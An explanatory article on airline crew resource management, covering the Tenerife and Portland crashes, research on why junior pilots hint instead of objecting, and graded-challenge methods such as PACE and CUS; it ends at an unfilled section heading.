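# Crew resource management and training junior crew to challenge captains

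## What is crew resource management, and which crashes led to it?

Crew resource management (CRM) is the training that airlines give their crews in communication, leadership, monitoring and decision-making. These skills are distinct from aircraft handling, but since the 1990s many airlines have included CRM in their technical training rather than teaching it only as a separate course. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers who include working airline captains, adopts the usual definition of CRM as using all available information, equipment and people to operate a flight safely and efficiently. The law now requires the training for pilots and cabin crew. It began as a response to a series of crashes in the 1970s that investigators blamed in part on authoritarian captains. Most histories of the subject mention two of them, at Tenerife in 1977 and at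 Portland, Oregon, in 1978. The popular account of an arrogant captain and a silent crew is only partly right about either crash.

### Who does what in a cockpit

An airliner has two pilots: the captain, who is in command, and the first officer, who ranks below the captain but is fully qualified to fly and land the aircraft. Jets of the 1960s and 1970s usually also carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots at a panel of gauges and managed the fuel, engines, and electrical and hydraulic systems. Later designs automated most of that work, and the job disappeared. Both crashes below involved three-person cockpit crews, and in both the flight engineer matters at least as much as the first officer.

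On each leg, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who typically works the radio, reads the checklists and watches for mistakes. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles between legs, but the captain remains in command even when the first officer is flying. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and give that person final authority over it, and international rules are much the same. The captain therefore decides whether to take off, land or divert.

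No rule forbids a first officer to object, but the captain may hear the objection and carry on. How readily a junior objects depends on what pilots and psychologists call the authority gradient, the difference in perceived authority between the senior and junior members of a crew. The gradient is steep when the junior rarely questions the senior. It varies from crew to crew, even though the captain's legal authority is the same on every flight. It is steep between a famous instructor and a newcomer, and shallow between two captains of similar age flying together.

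### Tenerife, 27 March 1977

The two Boeing 747s that collided at Tenerife had been diverted there from Las Palmas, on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria. A bomb had exploded in the Las Palmas terminal, and the threat of a second closed the airport and sent much of its traffic to Los Rodeos on Tenerife. Parked aircraft soon blocked the taxiway at Los Rodeos, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway, turn round at the far end and take off in the opposite direction. Late in the afternoon, KLM flight 4805 was on the runway with Pan Am flight 1736 behind it. The controller wanted the KLM aircraft to go to the end and turn, and the Pan Am aircraft to leave by the third exit on the left.

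NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* lists the KLM cockpit crew as Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, First Officer Klaas Meurs and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder. The gap in standing between the captain and the other two was greater than their titles suggest. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) note that he had been an instructor for more than ten years and had only recently gone back to flying routes. The Spanish investigators wrote of his "great prestige".

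A crew needs two separate permissions before taking off. The air traffic control (ATC) clearance gives the route to fly once airborne, and the take-off clearance is permission to start rolling. The KLM crew received only the ATC clearance.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reproduces the cockpit recordings in its study of the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*. At 17:05:41, with the KLM aircraft at the end of the runway, the first officer said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain answered that he knew, and told him to ask for it. In this first challenge, the first officer stated the problem bluntly and the captain accepted it at once. Popular accounts of a cowed first officer tend to leave this out.

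The first officer asked, and at 17:05:53 the controller began reading out the route. At 17:06:09 the first officer started to repeat it back. He was still talking when the captain released the brakes and, a second later, said "Let's go." As half a minute before, the crew lacked a permission they needed, but now the aircraft was moving. This time the first officer didn't tell the captain or ask the tower for the permission. He ended his read-back with "We're now at take-off." He may have been reporting what he saw or hoping the tower would catch the error, but nobody could ask him because everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died.

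The controller took the words to mean that KLM was in position and waiting. He replied "Okay", and about two seconds later told the crew to stand by for take-off. At the same moment the Pan Am crew, uneasy about what they had heard, radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. Because the two transmissions were on the same frequency, they interfered with each other, and a shrill whistle lasting three or four seconds in the KLM cockpit covered the two messages most likely to have stopped the take-off.

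The KLM crew could hear the controller ask Pan Am to report when it was clear of the runway, and Pan Am agree to do so. The flight engineer inferred that Pan Am might still be on the runway. At 17:06:32, about 21 seconds after the captain had released the brakes, he asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question, so the flight engineer repeated it, this time naming the Pan American. "Oh, yes," the captain said emphatically. Neither the flight engineer nor the first officer raised the matter again. The aircraft collided at 17:06:47, killing all 248 people on the KLM aircraft and 335 on the Pan Am. With 583 deaths, it is the deadliest accident in aviation history.

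The flight engineer first asked whether the other aircraft was clear fifteen seconds before the impact, and he spent three of those seconds repeating the question. Nobody can tell from the transcript whether there would have been enough runway left to stop if he had demanded it instead. But the captain could answer the question with "yes", which would not have answered a demand to stop.

Spain investigated because the collision happened on its soil. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists four things the captain did as the fundamental cause: he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and told his flight engineer emphatically that the runway was clear. The list does not include the silence of the two junior crew members. The investigators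 wrote in their narrative that the two men made no further objection, "perhaps influenced" by the captain's prestige, which made it hard to imagine such an expert making so large an error. People often leave out the "perhaps" when they retell the story. The explanation is a reasonable guess about what two men who died were thinking, but the first officer's blunt remark less than a minute earlier is some evidence against it. The flight engineer may also simply have believed the captain's answer.

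The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) saw the cause differently in its own report and comments. The Aviation Safety Network's accident database includes part of the board's statement of the cause. The board emphasised a misunderstanding, in which both sides had used ordinary terminology that was open to misinterpretation. It accepted that the KLM aircraft took off prematurely, but said this led to a collision only in combination with other circumstances, including Pan Am missing its exit. The Spanish investigators also knew about the missed exit but thought it "not very relevant", because Pan Am had never reported the runway clear and had twice stated that it was taxiing there.

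Both countries had an interest in the dispute, since the captain was Dutch and the controllers worked for Spain. Still, the Dutch point about language has good support from the Spanish side. When the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first listened to the tower tape together, hardly anyone understood "we are now at take-off" to mean that the aircraft was already rolling. The dispute matters less to the history of CRM than one might expect. Even if the captain sincerely believed that he had permission, there was still an aircraft in front of him. His flight engineer had worked that out from the radio, but the information did not reach the captain in a form that changed what he did.

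Much of what went wrong had nothing to do with rank. Low cloud was blowing across the airfield. Between about 17 and 5 minutes before the crash, visibility on the runway fell from two or three kilometres to 300 metres. The controllers could see neither aircraft, and the runway's centreline lights were out of service. The radio interference was bad luck, and both sides used imprecise phrasing.

Veldhuyzen van Zanten also had to keep within a limit on his crew's duty hours. In December 1976 the Netherlands had taken away captains' discretion to extend those hours, and a captain who overran could face a fine, prison or the loss of his licence. The new limit was so complicated to calculate that KLM urged crews to phone or radio the company for it. He had radioed Amsterdam from Tenerife and learned that he would probably be all right if he left before a certain time. The Spanish investigators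 thought the deadline weighed on him.

McCreary and colleagues also use the organisational theorist Karl Weick's explanation that people under stress fall back on what they learned first. In a flight simulator, the instructor plays the controller and issues the take-off clearance. A captain who had done this for ten years might, under strain, clear himself to take off. By the same theory, the first officer and flight engineer fell back on deference. The explanation fits the facts well, but it would be hard to test against a single accident.

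Based on its reading of the causes, the Spanish board recommended exact compliance with clearances and the use of standard, unequivocal language. It also recommended that controllers keep the word "take-off" out of a route clearance and leave time between that clearance and permission to take off. None of these recommendations concerned how crew members talk to each other. The FAA's study, written decades later, does draw a lesson about crew communication, and faults the flight engineer for not insisting that the captain listen to him. Tenerife is therefore a founding case of CRM partly in retrospect. An official call for training came only after a slower, simpler accident.

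### United Airlines flight 173, 28 December 1978

United flight 173 was a four-engined DC-8 travelling from Denver to Portland with 181 passengers and eight crew. The first officer was flying. When the crew lowered the landing gear on the approach, it dropped with a thump and a jolt, and the cockpit lights did not show that all the wheels had locked. Such a fault is worrying but seldom deadly. The captain broke off the approach and kept the aircraft circling at low altitude southeast of the airport while the crew worked on the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The delay lasted about an hour, according to the summary in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot make rules.

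When the delay began, the aircraft had enough fuel for just over an hour. It had about 13,332 pounds (roughly six tonnes) on board and was burning about 13,209 pounds an hour, or 220 pounds a minute, according to figures from the NTSB's full report quoted by the pilots' website Code 7700 (2019). The rate was high because the crew had left the wheels and flaps down, which adds a great deal of drag, as Australian Aviation's *Air Safety* explains.

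The two junior crew members did talk about fuel. About twenty-five minutes before the crash, the cockpit recording captured the captain asking for a landing weight that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer replied that fifteen minutes would run them really low. His remark was accurate and relevant, but he didn't ask the captain to do anything, and the captain went on with his preparations. When the first engine began to fail, about eight minutes before the crash, the first officer told the captain they were losing an engine, and the captain asked why. The other engines then failed from lack of fuel, and at about 18:15 the DC-8 came down in a wooded, populated suburb some six nautical miles short of the airport. There was no fire. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died, and another twenty-three people were seriously injured.

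The Portland crash is easier to interpret than Tenerife because it involved only one aircraft and no disputed clearance. The crew had an hour, rather than fifteen seconds, to find the right words. The fuel gauge was in front of the flight engineer, whose job was to read it.

Even so, the accident was a less clear case of deference than retellings made it. FLYING's *A Watershed Event* reports that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel properly and to respond to it despite what his crew had told him. AVweb's *Close-Up* says the board listed as a contributing factor that the other two crew members were unable either to comprehend fully how critical the fuel was or to communicate their concern effectively. A flight engineer who knows the tanks are nearly dry and only hints at it needs to learn to speak up, but one who has not realized how little fuel is left needs to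 learn to watch it.

Australian Aviation's account leans towards the second diagnosis and blames repeated misreadings of the gauges. Figures reproduced by Code 7700 allow a rough check. The probable errors of the individual tank gauges added up to at most 685 pounds, or about three minutes of flying. The less accurate instrument, a single display of total fuel, could have been wrong by as much as 3,961 pounds, or eighteen minutes. An error that large could have seriously harmed the crew's planning, but it could not have hidden that they had been circling for most of an hour on an hour's fuel, which anyone tracking the time might have noticed.

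Besides addressing fuel gauges, the NTSB asked the FAA in Recommendation A-79-47, reprinted in the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, to send a bulletin to the inspectors who oversee airlines. The inspectors were to urge their airlines to train crews in "flight deck resource management", with particular emphasis on participative management for captains and assertiveness training for the other cockpit crew. This was a mild measure, since the inspectors would only urge airlines to act, but it addressed the behavior of both captains and crew, and put captains first. Both kinds of training matter because teaching a flight engineer to speak more firmly does little good if the captain carries on regardless, and a captain who invites concerns gains nothing if the crew keep their worries to themselves.

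### The 1979 workshop and the first course

NASA, which does aeronautical as well as space research, had been studying the causes of airline accidents, and in 1979 it held an industry workshop called Resource Management on the Flightdeck. The psychologists Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm trace American CRM to this meeting in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. Research presented there attributed the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Participants used the name "cockpit resource management" for training that would reduce pilot error by making better use of the people on the flight deck; "crew" later replaced "cockpit". Many of the airlines left committed to developing such courses.

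The two crashes show fairly well why pilots' mistakes in operating aircraft could be called failures of management. The Tenerife captain was a senior instructor, and the Spanish investigators were puzzled that a man of his technical capacity could make so basic an error. The Portland aircraft could still fly and land as long as it had fuel. More practice at handling a 747 or a DC-8 would not have helped in either case. Both crews already had information that might have saved the aircraft, but the flight engineer's inference about Pan Am at Tenerife and the fuel reading at Portland went unused. If a crew member who knows something counts as a resource, as a radio or a fuel gauge does, then each captain failed to use the resources he had. Using resources well is an ordinary subject of management, which suggested that the airlines might borrow a remedy from people who trained managers.

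It also fit the evidence better than the simpler idea that some captains were bullies. Pollitt and colleagues describe the workshop as a response to accidents "attributed in part to authoritarian captains", and that was certainly one of the concerns. But a course aimed only at such captains would have missed these two, because neither shouted anyone down in the exchanges that mattered. One confidently gave a wrong answer, and the other was preoccupied with the landing gear.

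Helmreich and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Dutch airline KLM, whose aircraft had caused the Tenerife collision, was also developing crew training in the late 1970s, based on the work of the human-factors researcher Elwyn Edwards. United, which had lost the DC-8 at Portland, started the first comprehensive programme in the United States in 1981.

United developed the course with consultants who had until then trained corporate managers, and modelled it closely on their "Managerial Grid". This scheme, by the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, rates managers on their concern for people and their concern for getting the work done. Pilots attended an intensive seminar and diagnosed their own management style. This and other courses of the period aimed to correct two faults in individuals: authoritarian behaviour in captains and a lack of assertiveness in juniors. The NTSB's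 recommendation had made roughly the same division between captains and juniors.

Many of these early courses also used games unrelated to flying. In "Lost on the Moon", a popular one, participants ranked the supplies they would need to survive there. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to tamper with their personalities. A more practical problem was that the courses recommended general strategies for dealing with other people without clearly defining what a crew member should do in the cockpit. A flight engineer could leave convinced that he should be more assertive and still not know what to say to a captain who was running out of fuel.

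## Why do junior pilots hint when they should object?

A junior pilot can fail to stop a captain's mistake by not noticing it, noticing it but saying nothing, or raising it so mildly that the captain does not act. These failures look much the same to an observer because the captain carries on each time, but the remedy depends on which one occurred, as with the Portland flight engineer. Each of the studies below detects only one or two of these failures, so they can't show how often deference, rather than inattention, lets a mistake through.

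### Missing the error, or keeping quiet about it

The best-known figure comes from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The board re-examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had blamed at least partly on the crew, including the Portland crash, and listed 302 specific errors. In 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 per cent, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. That category includes first officers who saw the error and kept quiet, as well as those who were looking at a chart and never saw it. HuffPost therefore overstated the finding when it later reported that 84 per cent of these accidents happened because first officers were reluctant to contradict senior pilots.

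The board's other findings fit either explanation. Captains' errors of omission in tactical decisions, such as failing to abandon a bad approach, most often went unchallenged. An omission is easy to miss because nothing changes in the cockpit when the captain should have acted. It is also awkward to challenge because the junior has to propose a new course of action instead of correcting a number. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job, and a beginner may be both slow to notice a problem and reluctant to mention it.

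In over 80 per cent of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. That share looks high, since pilots commonly take turns flying. It may be high because first officers have trouble correcting captains, or because captains keep the difficult legs for themselves. The board knew how long the two pilots had been flying together in only 15 of the accidents, and 11 of those happened on their first day together. A first officer who met the captain that morning can't know how the captain takes criticism, but new pairings are also common on uneventful flights.

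### What softening does to a suggestion

Pilots who do speak often use what linguists call mitigated speech, wording softened to avoid giving offence. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, studied it for NASA in the cockpit transcripts of eight airline accidents, again including Portland. They divided the talk into 1,725 speech acts, or utterances classed by whether the speaker was asking, ordering, suggesting, reporting or acknowledging, and scored the wording on a four-level scale. "Listen, close that damn window right now" is aggravated, "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated.

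Such scores depend on judgement, so the researchers asked six airline crew members to rate 31 remarks from the transcripts. They agreed with the researchers 80.1 per cent of the time, just above the usual minimum of 80.

Requests to superiors were softer, on average, than requests to subordinates. Goguen and colleagues also found that speakers used softer language to introduce topics that nobody else took up than to introduce topics that caught on. They called a suggestion from anyone but the captain a "draft order", because the crew would not act on it without the captain's approval. The draft orders that captains left unapproved were also softer than the ones they approved. The comparison of draft orders rests on only 62 suggestions, but a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

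This is good evidence that softly worded suggestions fail more often, but weaker evidence that the wording is the cause. A first officer who only half believes in an idea will probably put it tentatively, and the captain may reject it because it is a poor idea. Or the first officer may hint because the captain has already dismissed earlier remarks. All eight flights ended in accidents, so the transcripts can't show whether crews on safe flights talk differently. Goguen and colleagues knew this and proposed simulator experiments to test whether plainer speech would improve crew performance.

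They also found that requests became more direct once a crew recognised a problem, and more direct still in an emergency. They defined an emergency as starting when the whole crew was attending to the situation that led to the accident. Other crew members can suggest that everyone look at something, but only the captain can insist on it, so in practice the emergency began when the captain noticed. A flight engineer who alone sees the danger is still in the earlier period, when people speak less directly. The most direct requests therefore come when the captain, who most needs to hear them, already knows about the danger.

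### Fischer and Orasanu's four studies

A transcript records only what one crew said in one situation. For *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA instead presented the same situations to many pilots on paper.

The research began with 157 male pilots from three large US airlines, 69 captains and 88 first officers. Each pilot read eight short incidents in which the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake, then wrote down exactly what he would say. Captains read about a first officer's mistakes, and first officers read about a captain's. In one incident, the aircraft is cruising in cloud at 31,000 feet and the radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead. Thunderstorms have been reported hidden in the cloud, the ride is getting rough, and the pilot flying is holding his course. The reader's stated goal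 was to make sure the aircraft stayed out of that area.

*Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, an earlier progress report by Fischer, contains the incidents in the German translation she prepared for European pilots. In one, the pilot flying climbs past the altitude where the controller told him to level off. In another, he flies the approach without the extra speed the crew had agreed on, and in a third, he has fallen asleep while the autopilot is malfunctioning. Every incident had a low-risk and a high-risk version. In the low-risk version of the climb, he is 200 feet too high and the nearest traffic is well off to the left. In the high-risk version, he is 800 feet too high and climbing more than twice as fast, with the other aircraft only slightly to the left. The mistakes also differed in how much they would embarrass the person who made them.

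Fischer and Orasanu sorted the answers into eight classes. Six are requests for the other pilot or the crew to act, and two concern what the speaker will do. All the examples come from the thunderstorm incident.

| Class | Example | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Orders the other pilot to act |
| Crew-obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Asserts that the crew has to act |
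| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Proposes an action for the crew |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Asks what the other pilot wants to do |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | States a preference without making a request |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | Points to a problem or goal and names no action |
| Self-directive | "I am going to get a clearance to deviate around these storms." | Announces the speaker's own action |
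| Permission-seeking question | "You want me to ask for clearance to deviate around this weather?" | Offers an action and waits for approval |

Under this scheme, the Portland flight engineer's remark that fifteen more minutes would run them low on fuel was a hint. Sorting real answers took some judgement, but Fischer writes in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, her final report to NASA, that two coders working separately chose the same class 90 per cent of the time.

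Captains mostly gave commands, and did so about three times as often as first officers. First officers mostly hinted, about three times as often as captains did. When the speaker was the one who would act, captains announced what they were going to do 91 per cent of the time, whereas first officers asked permission in 57 per cent of cases.

Captains and first officers were both more direct when the risk was higher. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. Among first officers' requests, crew-obligation statements rose from 4 to 16 per cent, and direct requests overall, which also include commands and suggestions, rose from 24 to 47 per cent. Hints were still first officers' most common choice, even at high risk. These comparisons exclude 50 of the 157 pilots, whose own ratings did not separate how risky an incident was from how embarrassing it was.

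The effect of embarrassment depended on the risk. At high risk, first officers hinted more about a captain's gross errors than about equally dangerous oversights, even though gross and dangerous errors most need a blunt correction. This fits politeness theory, a standard account in linguistics, which predicts that people become less direct as a correction becomes more embarrassing to the hearer. At low risk, first officers did the opposite and were blunter about gross errors than about oversights.

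Fischer and Orasanu then gave the same incidents to 376 pilots, 180 captains and 196 first officers, from three European countries. The gap between the ranks was narrower than among the Americans, because European captains hinted more than American captains and European first officers gave more commands than American first officers. Fischer and Orasanu had expected a wider gap, since earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had found European crews more hierarchical. At high risk, first officers from one country relied mainly on commands, those from another behaved like the Americans, and those from the third hardly changed their wording. Fischer and Orasanu suspect that the surveys and their own study differed because of their methods. The surveys had asked pilots whether they agreed with general statements about questioning a captain, while the booklets asked how they would actually do it.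 A pilot's views on hierarchy may therefore not predict how he will word an objection.

Rank mattered more than gender in how directly pilots spoke. Fischer and Orasanu compared 31 American women (Fischer's final report gives 28) with men of similar experience. Like the men, the women captains mainly gave commands and the women first officers mainly hinted. The women gave reasons more often than the men, in 64 per cent of their requests. With only 12 women captains and at most 19 women first officers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in directness.

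The remaining study tested which wordings work. This time 63 pilots from one US airline, 31 captains and 32 first officers, imagined that they had just made the mistake themselves. They rated from 1 to 9 how effectively each kind of wording would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Half saw the wording alone, and half saw it with a reason. Captains and first officers both rated "we need to" statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Adding a reason raised the rating without making the request seem less direct. Based on these ratings, a first officer facing the storm would do well to mention what is on the radar and then say that the crew needs to turn.

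Captains also rated first officers' hints as more effective than their commands, so first officers may hint because captains prefer it, not simply because they are timid. Fischer reports a moderate correlation (0.46) between how effective captains judged each kind of wording to be and how often first officers had used it. Many of the hints were also fairly pointed. "Clearance was to 9000!" doesn't specify an action, but a captain who hears it can hardly doubt what to do.

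However, the definition of "effective" favoured polite wording. To get the top rating, a remark had to suit the problem and also keep a good atmosphere in the crew, so a rude one could lose marks even if every captain would have obeyed it. The captains were also reading the hints on a page and knew that the speaker was trying to correct them, which a busy captain may not realise. Fischer describes two ways a hint can go wrong. The captain may take it at face value and miss the request, or he may mistake politeness for indecision and not take it seriously. Either mistake could partly explain why Goguen and colleagues had found soft suggestions failing in real cockpits.

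The pilots in these studies all answered in writing, and none was tired, short of time or sitting next to a real captain. Their answers were also opening remarks, and Fischer points out that nobody knows what the first officers would have said next if the captain had ignored them. A hint is a reasonable way to begin if something firmer follows. The American pilots were also volunteers rather than a random sample. By the time of the progress report, Fischer had sent 1,000 booklets to representatives of the three airlines for their pilots, and 161 pilots had replied. Pilots who volunteer to write about correcting captains may be more comfortable doing it than their colleagues.

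### Saying nothing

Since the 1990s, airlines have combined CRM with threat and error management, a model in which pilots look for hazards and catch each other's mistakes before they cause harm. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Psychological Safety on the Flight Deck* notes that this model relies on the assumption that pilots always speak up, admit mistakes and ask for help.

In a survey of 249 UK airline pilots, nearly 40 per cent of the first officers said they had failed to tell a captain about a safety concern on more than one occasion. Their reasons included deference to the captain's experience and authority, and a wish to avoid conflict. The Flight Safety Foundation, which reports these figures from an NTSB investigation, dates the survey to 1992, but the paper listed as the source, by J. Wheale, comes from a symposium in October 1983. If the earlier date is right, the pilots answered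 when CRM courses were only a few years old, and we can infer little from the figure about crews who have had the training since the start of their careers.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 airline crew members about past occasions for speaking up and found that they had stayed silent in half of them. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew. Neither group is at the bottom of the hierarchy, but both work directly under the captain, so whom they would have to challenge may matter more than how low they rank. The reasons for silence were mainly fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure, and they varied between crew groups.

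The figure of one half depends on memory, which may make silence look more common than it is. Someone who mentioned a wrong altitude and saw the captain fix it may have forgotten it by the next day, while someone who kept quiet and worried may remember it for years. Surveys of this kind also can't count errors that nobody noticed.

Perkins (2024), in *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training*, looks more closely at how captains silence first officers. Her doctoral dissertation uses data from about 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading US airline, including interviews and surveys around a lecture-based course. She describes a "Safety Voice Reduction Sequence", in which certain behaviours by a captain make the first officer feel less safe speaking up. The captains' habits she discusses include micromanaging, and first officers' responses include doing the bare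 minimum. The surveys tracked how highly pilots valued interpersonal skills, so they are little help in estimating how often anyone kept quiet. The interviews are better suited to explaining how a talkative first officer goes quiet over a few hours with the wrong captain.

### What the junior pilot has to weigh

Investigators seldom get to ask a first officer why she did not press her point, but they could after a cargo turboprop crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas, in January 2009, because both pilots survived. The NTSB's *Crash During Approach to Landing, Empire Airlines Flight 8284* (2011) describes the accident. The first officer was flying an approach in icing conditions when the flaps extended unevenly. The pilots' training called for them to break off the approach and climb away. She asked the captain whether she should, and he dismissed the idea.

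The first officer told the investigators that asking whether to go around was her way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to. When the captain refused, she assumed he had a good reason and trusted his judgement. Her trust is understandable given the Flight Safety Foundation's account, in which he had nearly 14,000 flying hours and colleagues called him a "guru", while she had about 2,100 hours and very little experience of ice. He then took over the controls. She was still worried and felt that she should have called again for a go-around, but could not explain afterwards why she had said nothing.

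Captains are usually right, so when an experienced captain seems calm about a problem, the first officer has some reason to think it is under control. An unnecessary objection is fairly certain to cause a little awkwardness, while silence usually does no harm because most errors have no serious consequences. Even a slight chance of a crash should outweigh that awkwardness, but a first officer who has kept quiet a dozen times without harm has learned to expect that silence is safe. Hinting seems to solve the problem because it passes on the information and lets the captain correct the error without having lost an argument.

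Concern for the working relationship is the best-supported explanation for why junior pilots hold back. The UK first officers mentioned avoiding conflict, Bienefeld and Grote's crew members feared damaging relationships, and the Lubbock first officer did not want to cause offense. The next best-supported explanation is trust in the captain's experience, which appears in the UK survey and at Lubbock and would fit the large number of first-year first officers in the NTSB's 37 accidents. Bienefeld and Grote's respondents also feared punishment, which might mean damage to a career, but people can fear punishment even where it is rare.

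Doubt about being right surely plays some part, especially for a beginner, but it is harder to assess, partly because it is hard to distinguish from trust in the captain. Fischer and Orasanu's first officers had little reason for doubt, because the booklet told them what was wrong and what they wanted to achieve. They weren't risking their careers either, since the captain was fictional. They still hinted more than they did anything else, which looks more like habit than calculation. Fischer and Orasanu think that pilots of both ranks find it hard to overcome ingrained ways of talking to superiors and subordinates, and to turn an abstract idea such as teamwork into actual sentences. They recommended giving crews examples of such sentences and coaching them in their use.

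## How are crews taught to challenge a captain?

The first CRM courses told junior pilots to be more assertive but not what to say. Later courses taught them specific wording, which some airlines eventually wrote into their procedures. Helmreich and colleagues divide this history into five generations, and later writers have added a sixth. Pollitt and colleagues think the change was slower and more piecemeal than the numbering implies. Airlines were still running second-generation courses when the fifth generation appeared.

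### From personal style to threat and error management

The management seminars of the early 1980s were meant to change individual pilots' styles, but in the mid-1980s the emphasis moved to the crew as a group. Delta Air Lines' course, which was typical, covered team building, briefings, stress and situation awareness (knowing what the aircraft is doing and is about to do). In practice, the course taught captains to explain their plans and juniors to keep the rest of the crew informed. Pilots liked these courses better than the earlier ones, but still complained of "psycho-babble" and particularly disliked the word "synergy".

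In the early 1990s, airlines began to teach CRM alongside technical skills and to specify particular behaviours. Courses on automation, for example, taught pilots to verify and acknowledge each change to the flight computer, which gave a first officer a routine reason to check the captain's entries. Several airlines also gave new captains a separate leadership course.

In 1990 the FAA took this further by introducing a voluntary scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program. Airlines that joined could design their own training, but they had to teach CRM to every flight crew and have them practise it on complete simulated flights. Some airlines also added CRM behaviours to their checklists. This makes speaking up easier, because reading out a checklist item is part of the first officer's job rather than an unprompted criticism.

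By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues worried that crews had forgotten the purpose of CRM. When asked to define it, crews typically said it was training to help them work together better, and did not mention errors. The researchers proposed presenting CRM as a way to manage errors, which even good pilots make. A crew can avoid an error, trap it before it takes effect, or mitigate its consequences.

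Helmreich and colleagues give the example of a wrong waypoint in the flight computer, which could steer an aircraft into a hillside. A careful briefing might prevent the mistake, a cross-check might catch it before the crew executes the entry, and monitoring the aircraft's position might reveal it in time to avoid a crash. A first officer who corrects the waypoint is trapping an error, which is less personal than defying a captain. In return, the captain has to accept corrections as normal, and the airline has to refrain from punishing honest mistakes. Helmreich and colleagues were advocates of this approach, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet tested its effect.

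Threat and error management, the current model, also covers hazards that the crew did not create, such as high ground, bad weather or a controller's mistake. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guide for trainers, *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2023), compares the model to defensive driving. The junior is meant to speak up earlier, before anyone has made a mistake, when mentioning a thunderstorm fifty miles ahead embarrasses nobody. The captain should discuss such threats in advance and plan for them. British Airways describes its CRM training in these terms, and still uses the older trio of avoid, trap and mitigate.

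### Graded challenges

A graded challenge is a sequence of increasingly direct objections. The best-known version comes from Bob Besco, an aviation psychologist and retired American Airlines captain. Aviation Week's *P.A.C.I.N.G The Captain* describes the problem he was working on as the copilot's "Catch-22", being damned both for ignoring a captain's mistakes and for doing anything about them. His four steps are probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning (PACE). The example sentences below, which are not Besco's, illustrate the steps for a captain who is approaching the runway too high and too fast.

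| Step | What the first officer does | Example | When to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks about the plan | "We look high and fast. What's the plan?" | The answer does not deal with the problem |
| Alert | States the deviation and where it leads | "We're 20 knots fast. We won't be stable in time." | The captain acknowledges it but nothing changes |
| Challenge | Rejects the plan and names another | "This isn't safe. We need to go around." | The captain refuses or carries on |
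| Emergency warning | Warns of immediate danger and of a takeover | "Go around now or I'm taking control." | The aircraft is still not correcting |

A shorter method, called CUS, has three fixed openings: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". The speaker moves to the next one if the previous one changes nothing. A nervous first officer therefore does not have to compose an opening, and a captain who has taken the same course should recognise the third as an alarm. The first officer still has to add the problem and the remedy.

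Airlines teach different versions of graded assertiveness. In *Graded Assertiveness Training Models*, an anonymous thread on a pilots' forum, MrBrico (2010) asked which methods airlines taught and mentioned that Qantas had gone from four steps to five. Few of the replies answered the question. One pilot expected that he would be trying to remember what the E in the acronym stood for as the plane approached a mountain. Another posted an eleven-stage parody in which the passengers vote before the first officer touches the controls. A few anonymous replies can't establish what the profession thinks, but the objection that the steps take too long is serious.

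The CAA does not regard assertiveness as the normal way to begin, because most problems are not urgent and usually one pilot has just failed to notice something. An early hint such as "Looks like a bit of a tail wind" may be enough to make a captain slow down. A question such as "Looks like we are getting high - what's the plan?" is better, because it shows what the first officer is thinking and lets the captain explain without feeling caught out. The CAA's approach therefore allows the hints that Fischer and Orasanu's first officers favoured, as long as they come early.

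For an urgent problem, the CAA recommends an impersonal, specific statement that includes the solution: "We're not within the ATC height restriction, we need speed brake immediately". If that fails, some airlines have a reserved phrase, "Captain you must listen". *Standard Operating Procedures*, a manual from the Indonesian airline Susi Air, requires a captain who hears those exact words to abandon the present course of action and follow the one the other pilot wants, unless the captain determines that doing so would endanger the aircraft. The captain remains in command but needs a safety reason to refuse, whereas normally the first officer has to show that the captain's plan is unsafe. The CAA warns that such phrases can damage the working relationship, so crews should keep them for exceptional cases.

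### The two-challenge rule and taking control

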